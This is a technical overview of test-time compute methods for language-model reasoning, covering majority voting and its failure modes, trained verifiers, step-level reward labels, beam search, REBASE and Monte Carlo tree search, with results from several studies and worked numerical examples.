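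For the small Qwen model with 40 samples, this raised the average over starting temperatures from 36.5% to 38.7%, but the best result only from 40.8% to 41.0%. It mainly protects against choosing a bad temperature, so someone who has already tuned the temperature on similar problems would gain little.

### Parallel samples or longer reasoning

Developers train reasoning models to write long solutions in which the models check and revise their own work, so one can use extra compute for a longer solution instead of more solutions. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 90 AIME problems. It tested QwQ (a reasoning model from the Qwen team), LIMO, and three smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model by training them on R1's output.

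In one experiment, researchers lengthened each solution by deleting its final answer, adding "Wait" or "Alternatively" and having the model continue, up to 40 times. QwQ and the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, became steadily less accurate. The other three improved at first and then fluctuated. For every model, revision turned wrong answers into right ones on fewer than 10% of problems. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter distilled models kept their original wrong answer more than 70% of the time.

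Parallel samples did better at the same number of tokens, in both coverage and voting accuracy. Increasing the number of solutions from two to 16 raised voting accuracy from 59.8% to 72.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 41.8% to 51.3% for QwQ and from 24.0% to 40.0% for the smallest model. A vote between two solutions is no more accurate on average than a single solution. The experiment made the models continue after they had finished, which may be a poor use of extra length. A model trained to use a larger token budget could behave differently.

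Zeng and colleagues also found that correct solutions were on average shorter than incorrect solutions to the same question, for every model they tested. They built this into the vote. If answer $i$ has $c_i$ solutions with an average length of $l_i$ tokens, their Shortest Majority Vote gives it the score

$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{\log l_i}$$

and returns the answer with the highest score. The logarithm makes length a weak influence. Suppose four solutions averaging 4,000 tokens agree on one answer and five longer solutions agree on another. The group of four wins only if the group of five averages more than about 32,000 tokens, which was also the longest solution the experiment allowed. In practice the rule mostly decides ties and close contests.

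The measured gains are small and inconsistent across models, though Zeng and colleagues describe the improvement as significant. With 16 solutions per AIME problem, the length-aware vote changed accuracy by +0.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, −0.2 for the 14-billion one, +2.2 for the 1.5-billion one, −0.5 for QwQ and +1.1 for LIMO. Each of the 90 problems is worth 1.1 points. Length may also be a less reliable guide outside mathematics. Althoubi found that it predicted correctness well on open-ended mathematics, but on new benchmarks it lost more predictive power than any other signal for six of eight models.

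### How often wrong answers agree

Althoubi measured how concentrated a model's wrong answers are with the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from a model's samples for one problem are the same. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. If the six wrong answers are all different, the index is 0 and the right answer wins with two votes. If three of the wrong answers match, two others match each other and the sixth is different, the index is $(3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1)/(6 \times 5) = 0.27$, and the right answer loses three votes to two. If all six are the same, the index is 1 and the right answer loses six to two.

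The Qwen3 models make it possible to isolate the effect of reasoning, because a setting in the prompt switches it on or off while the weights stay the same. Separate reasoning and ordinary models usually also differ in size, training data and much else. Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 both ways, with eight samples per problem, on five benchmarks: MATH-500; AIME; AMC, an easier mathematics competition; GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each; and MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test across many subjects. The table gives the average collision index.

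| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers coincided more often when reasoning was on. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, they coincided far more often than chance even with reasoning off. If a model spread its errors evenly over the wrong options, the index would be 0.33 for a GPQA question, which has three wrong options, and 0.11 for an MMLU-Pro question, which has nine.

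The index is defined only for problems with at least two wrong samples, and a more accurate model has fewer such problems. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model had 25 with reasoning on and 117 with it off, so the two averages cover different problems, and the 25 are probably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. One of the ten comparisons dropped out because it had only seven such problems. The index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before. The ten comparisons aren't independent, because they come from only two models of one family.

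More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduces the number of errors. When more than half of the samples are right, the vote is right even if all the wrong samples agree. Althoubi uses the term "danger zone" for problems where fewer than half of the eight samples are right. Across the ten comparisons, an average of 36.9% of problems were in the danger zone with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on.

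Within the danger zone, voting still found the right answer on 9.8% of problems for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The lower rate for reasoning models is consistent with concentrated errors hurting voting, but the difference is not statistically significant ($p = 0.10$).

On MATH-500, Althoubi compared four reasoning models (the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and two Olmo models) with four others (the same Qwen3 models with reasoning off and two Gemma models). The reasoning models started with accuracies between 0.948 and 0.964 and gained 0.011 when going from one sample to eight. The others started between 0.844 and 0.902 and gained 0.035.

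On MATH-500, voting raised the accuracy of ordinary models about three times as much as that of reasoning models, but the reasoning models had only about a third as much room to improve. Both groups closed about a quarter of the gap between their starting accuracy and 1 (25.0% for the reasoning models and 24.9% for the others). On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models closed more of the gap than the others did, 16.3% compared with 9.1%.

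In absolute terms, a gain of 0.011 on MATH-500 is five or six problems, for eight times the compute.

### Voting can hurt most problems while the average rises

GPQA-Diamond is much harder than MATH-500 for small models. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions from two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A 64-sample vote had lower expected accuracy than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

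Both can be true because the gains and losses differ in size. If a single sample is right with probability $q$, voting over many samples raises accuracy by $1-q$ on questions where the right answer is the most common one and lowers it by $q$ on the rest. On a hard benchmark, $q$ is usually small on the questions where voting hurts, so each loss is small.

For example, suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them, a single sample is right 20% of the time and a wrong option is more common. On the other four, a single sample is right 60% of the time. Average accuracy with one sample is 36%. With many samples, voting gets the four questions right and the six wrong, which raises the average to 40% even though expected accuracy falls on 60% of the questions. The extreme cases in Bahuguna's data fit this account. The largest loss for Qwen was 47 points, on a question where nearly half of the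 samples were right but a wrong option was more common. The largest gain for Llama was 70 points, on a question where the right answer won the vote with about 30% of the samples.

The headline percentages are therefore largely a result of low voting accuracy. By this definition, voting is harmful on every question where the vote is wrong but at least one sample is right. Qwen's vote was right on about 73 of the 198 questions and harmful on 112, and no sample solved the remaining 13 or so. If a model's vote is right on 96% of MATH-500 problems, voting can be harmful on at most about 4% of them.

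The four-option format also contributes. A model that knows nothing about a question guesses right about a quarter of the time, and voting loses those lucky answers if a wrong option attracts more samples. Bahuguna treats Qwen as the better demonstration because Llama's single-sample accuracy, 27.3%, was barely above chance. Wrong samples are also split among only three options, so a right answer can't win with a 15% share as it might on an open-ended mathematics problem. Among the sciences, chemistry had the highest rate of harm for both models, at 66.7% for Qwen and 68.8% for Llama.

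Bahuguna found that agreement among samples did not show which questions were safe to vote on, so a system could not use it to avoid the harm. On questions where at least 75% of the samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. He also tested a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their answer if at least six agree, and otherwise votes over 64. Like early stopping, the rule saved compute without improving the answers. It used an average of 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always voting over 64.

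The model's confidence in its answer was no better a guide. Bahuguna compared the probabilities Qwen assigned to the option letters in samples that disagreed with the most common answer to their question. The median odds in favor of the letter it wrote were hundreds of millions to one. The reasoning has apparently settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter, so the letter's probability reveals little about whether the reasoning was sound.

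Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used simulation to test whether the samples on these questions are as independent as the theory assumes, or whether some other dependence makes them agree on wrong answers. They measured how strongly samples agreed in groups whose most common answer was wrong. For each question, they then used the model's other groups of samples to estimate how likely it was to give each answer, drew independent votes from those probabilities, and measured how strongly the simulated votes agreed.

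For five open-weight models, the simulated votes reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME, so a stable preference for a particular wrong answer was enough to explain it. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59–78% on AIME. Allowing the preference to vary between groups more than accounted for the rest. The GPT-4.1 samples came from a public dataset that doesn't record the sampling temperature, so the difference may come from how the samples were collected rather than from the model.

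### Small models and narrow wins

Voting can fail in the opposite way, when the answers are so scattered that a few samples can't show which is most common. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. They ran each model at 16-bit precision and in a quantized version, which stores the weights in 4 bits. On the first 200 problems of GSM8K and of MATH-500, they compared the greedy answer with a vote over five samples.

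For each model and benchmark, the net gain from voting is the percentage of problems on which the vote corrected a wrong greedy answer minus the percentage on which it replaced a right greedy answer with a wrong one. The 16-bit Qwen model gained only 1.5 points on GSM8K because voting helped on 12.0% of problems and hurt on 10.5%. The 16-bit Gemma model gained 7.0 points because voting helped on 11.0% and hurt on 4.0%.

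In one of the eight combinations, voting was less accurate than greedy decoding. The quantized Qwen model fell from 12.5% to 9.5% on MATH-500, with voting helping on 8 problems (4%) and hurting on 14 (7%). If voting were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so this result could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues used one random seed and say that repeating the run with more seeds is the first experiment they would add.

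The better-supported finding is that winning answers often had few votes. The 16-bit Qwen model gave an average of 3.8 different answers in five samples, and on 72% of problems the winning answer had at most two votes. Across the models, such narrow wins accounted for 80–90% of the cases where voting hurt, and in 42–67% of those cases the right answer was among the five samples but lost. Quantization made the answers more scattered, and the share of narrow wins rose from 72% to 84% for Qwen and from 47% to 62% for Gemma.

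Yang and colleagues found that right answers were sometimes outvoted, and they conclude that drawing more samples isn't the obvious remedy. Their data can't settle this, because they tested only five samples. With five votes and about four distinct answers, the winner depends partly on luck, which more samples would reduce. That would help only where the right answer is the model's most common one, and it wasn't on most of the GPQA-Diamond questions that Bahuguna sampled 64 times.

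### Where a trained verifier can help

When the right answer appears among the samples but loses the vote, a system needs another way to recognize it, and the model's own confidence rarely provides one. In Althoubi's tests, confidence-weighted voting gave the same answer as plain voting 98.5% of the time. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a separate verifier and compared it with voting on the same samples, which came from Qwen3-0.6B after further training by reinforcement learning. The verifier is a copy of that model, fine-tuned to produce the reasoning when given the problem and the final answer. Korman used the model's own attempts to train the verifier to assign higher probability to reasoning that led to a correct answer than to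 reasoning that led to a wrong one. The verifier scores a finished path by the probability of its reasoning given the problem and the path's answer, averaged over the tokens.

He tested best-of-32 selection on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines four given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. He kept only problems where some of the 32 samples were right and some wrong, since the selection rule makes no difference on the others. The figures below therefore cover only those problems, not the full benchmarks.

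| Problems | Verifier | Majority vote | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, all 3,483 | 96.9% | 75.3% | 56.1% |
| Countdown, right answers in the minority (1,387) | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, right answers in the majority (2,096) | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |
| GSM8K, all 472 | 76.5% | 75.4% | 63.8% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the minority (141) | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the majority (331) | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |

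When most samples are right, voting is nearly perfect, so a verifier can add almost nothing and can lower accuracy. On GSM8K, the verifier solved about 27 more of the 141 minority problems than voting did, but lost about 23 of the 331 that voting solved almost without error. The overall difference of about one point is within the noise. Using the verifier on the first group and voting on the second would have solved about 81% of the mixed problems, but this requires knowing which group each problem belongs to.

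The Countdown results are much better, perhaps because a Countdown answer is a whole expression that contains much of the solution, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number that bad reasoning can also reach. A trained verifier is also of little practical use on Countdown, because a calculator can check each expression. The GSM8K result is probably a better guide to other problems with numerical answers, though it comes from one very small model.

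The Countdown results also show that voting can beat random choice when right answers are in the minority, contrary to a remark of Korman's. Voting picked the right answer on 38.8% of those problems and random choice on 19.6%, because the wrong answers were scattered and the right answer could win with a minority of the votes. On GSM8K, voting did slightly worse than random choice, presumably because the wrong answers agreed more often.

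The verifier also had an advantage with few samples, because a vote needs several answers before a lead means much, while a verifier can accept the first path that scores above a threshold. With about two samples per problem on average, the verifier reached 74.7% on the mixed GSM8K problems and a vote that stops early reached 69.4%. With about eight samples, the verifier reached 76.2% and the vote 75.6%. On Countdown, the verifier with about two samples (76.7%) did better than voting with all 32 (75.3%).

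## How a verifier and Monte Carlo tree search choose paths

Korman's verifier scored paths that a model had already finished. Guided search has to score unfinished paths, so its verifier needs training data with a label on each step. An answer key can't supply those labels directly, because it covers only the final answer.

### Where step labels come from

Lightman and colleagues hired people to read solutions and mark whether each step was right. Labels up to the first wrong step are enough to train a PRM, and the most useful solutions to mark were convincing ones that ended in a wrong answer. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, is public, but when Snell and colleagues used it to train a PRM for PaLM 2, even best-of-N sampling could easily exploit the verifier's mistakes. They suspect this happened because PaLM 2's solutions differ from the GPT-4 solutions in the dataset.

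Rollouts can replace the human markers. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, takes the first $t$ steps of a solution, has a model finish the problem several times from there, and compares each final answer with the known one. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, write the resulting estimate as

$$c_t = \frac{\text{correct rollouts from step } t}{\text{all rollouts from step } t}.$$

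Snell and colleagues labeled their own data this way after getting poor results with PRM800K. They sampled 16 solutions per question and ran 16 rollouts from each step, so labeling a ten-step solution took about 160 rollouts.

The fraction itself can be used as a soft label. A hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeded and 0 if none did. Math-Shepherd used hard labels, which fit the idea that a beginning must be sound if it can still lead to the right answer. But a hard label is the same whether one rollout in 16 succeeded or all 16 did. Luo and colleagues tested how often PRMs classified individual steps correctly, and the PRM trained on soft labels scored 70.1%, compared with 63.3% for the one trained on hard labels. A PRM they trained to rank alternative next steps from the same beginning scored 64.2%.

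Soft labels give the score a definite meaning. Snell and colleagues trained their PRM to minimize the cross-entropy

$$-\left[\,y \log \hat{y} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})\,\right],$$

where $y$ is the soft label and $\hat{y}$ is the PRM's score. Over many similar partial solutions, this loss is smallest when $\hat{y}$ equals the average of $y$. The score therefore estimates the probability that the model will finish correctly from that point.

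*AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) avoids the extra rollouts. It samples complete solutions and derives a training target for each partial solution from the outcome of the complete solution it came from. One outcome gives little information about a partial solution, but the squared-error loss also pulls the prediction toward the average over many examples.

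When only the first mistake matters, there is no need to run rollouts from every step. OmegaPRM, by Luo and colleagues, finds that mistake by binary search. Suppose an eight-step solution ends in a wrong answer. OmegaPRM runs eight rollouts from step 4 and two succeed, so the first four steps are presumably sound. From step 6, four of eight succeed. From step 7, none do, so step 7 is the first wrong step. With $k$ rollouts per check and $M$ steps, binary search needs about $k \log_2 M$ rollouts instead of about $kM$. For eight rollouts per check and 16 steps, that is 32 instead of 128.

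OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and searches the wrong ones for further mistakes. It prefers wrong rollouts from beginnings that usually succeed, because these contain mistakes that the model could have avoided. For a rollout $r$ from a partial solution $s$, the preference is

$$\alpha^{1-c(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{length}(r)/L},$$

where $c(s)$ is the fraction of successful rollouts from $s$, and Luo and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $L = 500$ tokens. A wrong rollout of 500 tokens gets 0.84 if 90% of the rollouts from the same point succeeded, and 0.48 if only 10% did. With equal compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and rollouts from every step produced 200,000.

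Rollouts can mislabel correct steps as wrong and wrong steps as correct. If the model finishes a hard problem from a correct beginning only 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail 66% of the time, and the binary search places the first mistake too early. A rollout can also reach the right answer after a wrong step. To reduce these errors, Luo and colleagues dropped questions that were too hard or too easy for the model. Their method needs questions with known answers, so it can't label open-ended work.

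### Two meanings of a step score

A high score can mean that a step is correct, or that the partial solution will probably lead to the right answer. Human markers judge correctness, whereas soft labels measure the chance of success, which is the value of a partial solution. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reward models, which rate individual steps, from value models, which rate the reasoning path from a given point. Many papers use "PRM" for both. Snell and colleagues treat their PRM's scores as estimates of future success, while *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRM's score as a measure of how logically valid the current step is.

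For example, the remainder when $7^{100}$ is divided by 5 is 1. The table gives three possible first steps for finding it, with invented rollout counts.

| First step | Correct? | Rollouts that reach 1 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 leaves remainder 2, and the remainders of powers of 2 repeat every four | Yes | 15 of 16 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Multiply out $7^{100}$, starting with $7 \times 7 = 49$ | Yes | 2 of 16 | 0.13 | 1 |
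| 7 leaves remainder 3, and the remainders of powers of 3 repeat every four | No | 13 of 16 | 0.81 | 1 |

Multiplying out the power is valid, but the result has 85 digits and the model will almost certainly make a mistake along the way. The claim that 7 leaves remainder 3 is false, but it doesn't change the answer, because 3⁴ = 81 leaves remainder 1, just as 2⁴ does, and 100 is a multiple of 4.

If the verifier scores correctness, the search treats the first two beginnings as equally good and drops the false one. If the verifier scores value, the search drops the multiplication and keeps the false claim. Benchmarks grade only the final answer, so scoring value works better on them, though it can favor a path with faulty reasoning. Hard labels don't distinguish the three beginnings.

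A step's value also depends on which model continues from it. With a model that multiplies long numbers reliably, the second row would rise to nearly 16 of 16, even though the step itself would be the same. This is another reason a verifier may work poorly with a model other than the one that generated its training data.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) defines "value" differently, as 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer by valid steps and 0 otherwise. Under this definition, both correct first steps in the table have value 1, including the one that the model rarely completes, and the false one has value 0. A search can make only a limited number of attempts, so the probability of success is more useful to it than knowing whether a correct continuation exists.

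### Combining step scores

A PRM gives a finished path one score per step, but best-of-N and weighted voting need a single number. The usual choices are the last score, the lowest score and the product of all the scores, and these can rank the same paths differently.

| Path | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
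| 3 | 0.95, 0.7, 0.95, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.51 |

The last score favors path 1, the minimum favors path 2 and the product favors path 3.

Multiplying the step scores makes sense if each one is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are, because the product is then the probability that the whole path is right. Multiplying also penalizes longer paths, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. The minimum gives a path the score of its weakest step.

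When step scores are value estimates, the last score is the natural choice for rating the whole path, because it already takes account of every earlier step. Multiplying the scores would count the same doubt several times. Snell and colleagues likewise found that the last score worked best for their PRM, which learned from rollouts. Lightman and colleagues, who used human labels, found little difference between the product and the minimum. Luo and colleagues multiplied the scores even though they trained on soft labels.

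Some systems score a path by the average or the sum of its step scores. Cinquin and colleagues found that the last score, the average, the minimum and the product performed about equally well, and that the sum and the maximum did clearly worse. The sum grows with the number of steps, and the maximum depends only on the highest-scoring step.

If a path's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, it can never rise as the path grows. Kim and colleagues therefore stop a search when every unfinished path already scores below the level the system would accept. That condition stopped only about 5% of searches on MATH-500, so they loosened it to ignore branches whose first step scored badly. A last-step score gives no such guarantee because it can rise later. In the binary-search example, it rose from 0.25 after step 4 to 0.5 after step 6.

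### Beam search and lookahead

How much a search should rely on its verifier depends on which of the verifier's scores are accurate. Cinquin and colleagues note that if a verifier ranked next steps perfectly and a system could list every possible step, the system could just take the best one each time. If only the scores of finished paths were reliable, the system should collect finished paths and return the highest-scoring one. They place real verifiers between these cases, with scores for unfinished paths that are useful but unreliable.

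In the beam search of Snell and colleagues, with a budget of $N$ and a width of $M$, the best $N/M$ partial paths survive each round and get $M$ continuations each. A larger width makes the search rely more on the verifier. With $M = 1$, nothing is cut and the method reduces to independent sampling, while with $M = N$ only one path survives each round. For a budget of 256, Snell and colleagues tried widths of 4 and 16, which keep 64 and 16 paths. The meaning of "beam width" varies across papers, and Kim and colleagues use it for the number of partial paths that survive.

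The ranking can use the latest score or a running total. Cinquin and colleagues tried both, and reasoned that looking beyond the current step lets a search tolerate a weak step that leads to better ones. They also tested greedy best-first search, which extends the highest-scoring partial path anywhere in the tree, so it can return to a branch it left earlier. It finished fewer paths than their other searches.

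Lookahead search has the model continue from each candidate step for up to $k$ more steps at temperature 0, then judges the candidate by the verifier's score at the end. Beam search is the case $k = 0$. In the remainder problem, a verifier of correctness might give "multiply out $7^{100}$" a score of 0.9. Three steps later, the path may contain a multiplication error and score only 0.2, so the search would drop that candidate. Lookahead thus brings a correctness score closer to a value.

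Temperature 0 removes the randomness from this check, but the check then uses a single greedy continuation to represent all the ways the model might continue. The extra steps would add nothing if the verifier already estimated values exactly.

### Reward-balanced search

Beam search makes a sharp cut. When it has to keep two of three beginnings with scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, it discards one for a difference of 0.01, and it gives the two survivors equal numbers of continuations however far apart their scores are. REBASE, short for reward balanced search, is a method by Wu and colleagues that divides the continuations according to the scores. At depth $i$ of the tree, partial path $j$ receives

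$$W_j = \text{Round}\left(B_i \, \frac{\exp(R_j/T_b)}{\sum_k \exp(R_k/T_b)}\right)$$

continuations. Here $R_j$ is its PRM score, $B_i$ is the number of paths that the search still has to finish, and $T_b$ is the balance temperature, which works like the sampling temperature.

Suppose the budget is eight continuations, three partial paths score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the balance temperature is 0.2. Dividing the scores by 0.2 gives 4.5, 2.5 and 0.5, and the exponentials of these are 90.0, 12.2 and 1.6. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives shares of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. These shares of the budget are 6.93, 0.94 and 0.13 continuations, which round to 7, 1 and 0.

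The temperature determines how strongly continuations are concentrated on the highest-scoring paths. At 0.1, which Wu and colleagues used, the same scores give 8, 0 and 0 continuations. At 1, they give 4, 3 and 2, which add up to nine because all three numbers are rounded up. At 0.2, scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 give three continuations each, so a tiny difference no longer decides whether a path is continued. Adding 0.05 to every score changes nothing, because only the differences between scores matter.

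REBASE starts by generating $N$ first steps. After each round, it subtracts the number of finished paths from the budget and distributes the rest among the unfinished ones, until about $N$ paths are complete. It discards partial paths that receive no continuations, but unlike lookahead, it doesn't generate text only to evaluate other text.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search and REBASE move down the tree one level at a time and never reopen a branch they have dropped. MCTS starts again from the top on every visit. Each visit has four phases:

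1. Selection. Starting from the problem, the search repeatedly picks one of the existing next steps by a formula, until it reaches a partial solution with no continuations yet.
2. Expansion. The model writes several possible next steps from there, and the search adds them to the tree.
3. Simulation. The search estimates how good the new position is, for instance by having the model continue to a final answer and scoring the result.
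4. Backpropagation. The search adds the result to the running average of every step on the way back to the top and raises their visit counts by one.

In the remainder problem, the search might select "7 leaves remainder 2" on one visit, add two ways of continuing, finish one of them and get a score of 0.9 from the verifier. That score raises the average of "7 leaves remainder 2", so the search will select it more often on later visits.

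The selection formula has to balance steps that have done well against steps that few visits have tried. One common rule is PUCT, which Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero made well known. Feng and colleagues write it for language models as a choice of the step $a$ from partial solution $s$ with the largest

$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

$Q$ is the average result of earlier visits to the step, $N$ is the number of those visits, and $P$, the prior, is the probability the language model gave the step. The sum runs over all possible next steps from $s$. The second term is an exploration bonus, which is large for steps that have a high prior and that the search has seldom visited. The constant $c$ scales the bonus.

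Suppose $c = 1$ and the search has visited a partial solution's three continuations nine times in all. The square root is then 3.

| Step | Average result | Prior | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 × 3/7 = 0.214 | 0.914 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 × 3/3 = 0.300 | 0.800 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.300 | 0.900 |

The search visits A. Suppose this visit returns a low value, 0.2. A's average falls to $(6 \times 0.7 + 0.2)/7 = 0.629$, its visit count rises to 7, and the square root becomes $\sqrt{10} = 3.162$. The new totals are 0.826 for A, 0.816 for B and 0.916 for C, so the next visit goes to C.

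The search would have switched to C even if the visit to A had returned 0.7, A's usual result. A's total would then have been 0.898, still below C's, because each visit to A shrinks A's bonus and increases those of B and C. A would have been visited again only if the result had been above 0.83.

An older rule, UCT, leaves out the language model's own probabilities. Wu and colleagues used it in their MCTS experiments:

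$$Q(s) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(s)}}.$$

With $C = 1$ and the numbers above, UCT gives 1.31 to A, 1.55 to B and 2.08 to C. It would have chosen C at once, because C has had only one visit and UCT ignores the low prior the model gave it. The prior is useful when the model's first guesses are good. Besta and colleagues left it out of the PUCT variant they used in x1, their own implementation. Priors are also hard to use because a reasoning step is a string of many tokens. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.1%, so a search that used raw probabilities would have almost no exploration bonus. The priors in the example add up to 1, as they would if a system rescaled them across the steps it had sampled.

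Simulation is the step that differs most between systems. Cinquin and colleagues have the model finish the solution and pass back the verifier's score for the finished solution. Kim and colleagues also continue to an answer, but they sample several continuations at each step, follow the one with the best score, and keep the text in the tree for later visits to reuse. Feng and colleagues mostly skip the continuation. A trained value model scores the new position directly, as in AlphaZero, so each visit takes much less compute but depends entirely on that one score.

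A search also needs a rule for when to commit to a step. One version that Feng and colleagues tested makes several visits, chooses a next step at random with probability proportional to $N^{1/\tau}$, where $N$ is the step's visit count, and continues from there without going back. If three steps have 6, 2 and 1 visits, their probabilities are 67%, 22% and 11% with $\tau = 1$, and 88%, 10% and 2% with $\tau = 0.5$. Another version restarts from the problem every time, until it has enough complete answers or runs out of tokens.

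Researchers disagree about whether the exploration bonus is worth having at test time. Snell and colleagues argue that exploration mainly helps a system learn a value function, and that once a trained PRM supplies one, a search should exploit it. They therefore treat lookahead search as representative of MCTS-style methods. Kim and colleagues see an advantage in MCTS's ability to revisit a path with a low early score if the path still looks promising later. Whether such revisiting helps or wastes compute depends on how often the verifier's early scores are too low for paths that begin well.

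### How this differs from a board game

MCTS became well known through games such as Go, which have three features that are missing when a language model solves a mathematics problem.

A Go program can play a game to the end and determine who won. At test time the correct answer is unknown, so the search sends a verifier's estimate back up the tree instead. Feng and colleagues use a learned reward model as the verifier. In Besta and colleagues' search, a checker compares final answers with the known ones during training, and the value model's own prediction replaces the checker at test time. More visits average over more of the verifier's scores, which reduces random errors, but if the verifier consistently overrates a certain kind of mistake, no number of visits will correct it.

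The second difference is the number of possible moves. A Go board has 361 points, so a program can list every legal move, but a model can write an unlimited number of next steps. Systems therefore sample a few and search only among those. On GSM8K, Feng and colleagues allow at most six next steps per position, drop duplicates, and keep the set fixed once the search has expanded the position. If the model writes the crucial step only 10% of the time, six samples miss it 53% of the time, and searching further below that position cannot recover it. Feng and colleagues also tried treating each token as a move, which makes the set of moves finite but the tree much deeper.

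Cinquin and colleagues let the number of samples vary. Their rule draws another candidate step as long as the expected improvement in the best score exceeds a fixed cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\, f - m)\right] > c,$$

where $m$ is the best score so far and $f$ is the score of the next sample. Suppose the best step so far scores 0.7, a new one would score 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, and the cost is 0.05. The expected improvement is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, so another sample is worthwhile. Once a step with 0.9 turns up, the expected improvement is zero and sampling stops. The search doesn't know the distribution of scores in advance, so it estimates one from the scores it has already seen.

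The third difference is that every visit requires a large model to generate text, so searches have to be small. Wu and colleagues allowed 32, 64 or 128 expansions per problem. With so few visits, the averages are based on very little evidence. In the example, C's 0.6 comes from a single visit. The visits also have to run one after another, because each selection depends on the results of earlier visits.

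Kim and colleagues avoid the waiting by counting a visit as soon as it starts. If one worker is already exploring A in the example, A counts as having seven visits while its average stays at 0.7. A's total is then 0.898 and C's is 0.916, so a second worker explores C instead of A. The drawback is that some choices rely on incomplete statistics.

### Choosing an answer from the tree

A finished search usually leaves several complete paths with different final answers, so it needs a rule for choosing one. Besta and colleagues return the path with the highest final value, and Kim and colleagues return the one with the highest cumulative score. Both rules apply best-of-N to a tree. Search can also be combined with voting. Snell and colleagues finish beam search with a weighted vote over all $N$ surviving paths. Feng and colleagues tried a plain vote, the highest score and a weighted vote, and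 Wu and colleagues tried the same three rules with REBASE.

In the REBASE example, though, seven of the eight continuations descend from the beginning that scored 0.9. If that beginning misreads the problem, a vote of seven to one can look like strong agreement although it goes back to a single score. Even a plain vote over such a tree reflects the verifier's preferences, because the verifier's scores decided how many paths each beginning would have. Weighting the votes by score applies those preferences again. This fits the results of Wu and colleagues, who found that weighting improved greatly on plain voting when the paths were independent, but much less when REBASE had produced them. They suggest that the paths that survive REBASE all have similarly high scores, so weighting the votes by score changes little.

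The number of complete paths matters too. Wu and colleagues found that MCTS often left solutions unfinished, so a final vote had few answers to count. Partly for this reason, they designed REBASE to keep distributing its budget until it has that many complete paths.

Searching several times is one way to get more votes. Feng and colleagues distinguish repeated searches of one tree from searches that each sample new steps. Reusing the tree takes less compute because the model has already written much of the text, but every search is limited to the same steps, and the records of earlier searches influence later ones. Building a new tree for each search takes more compute, but each tree can contain a crucial step that the others lack.

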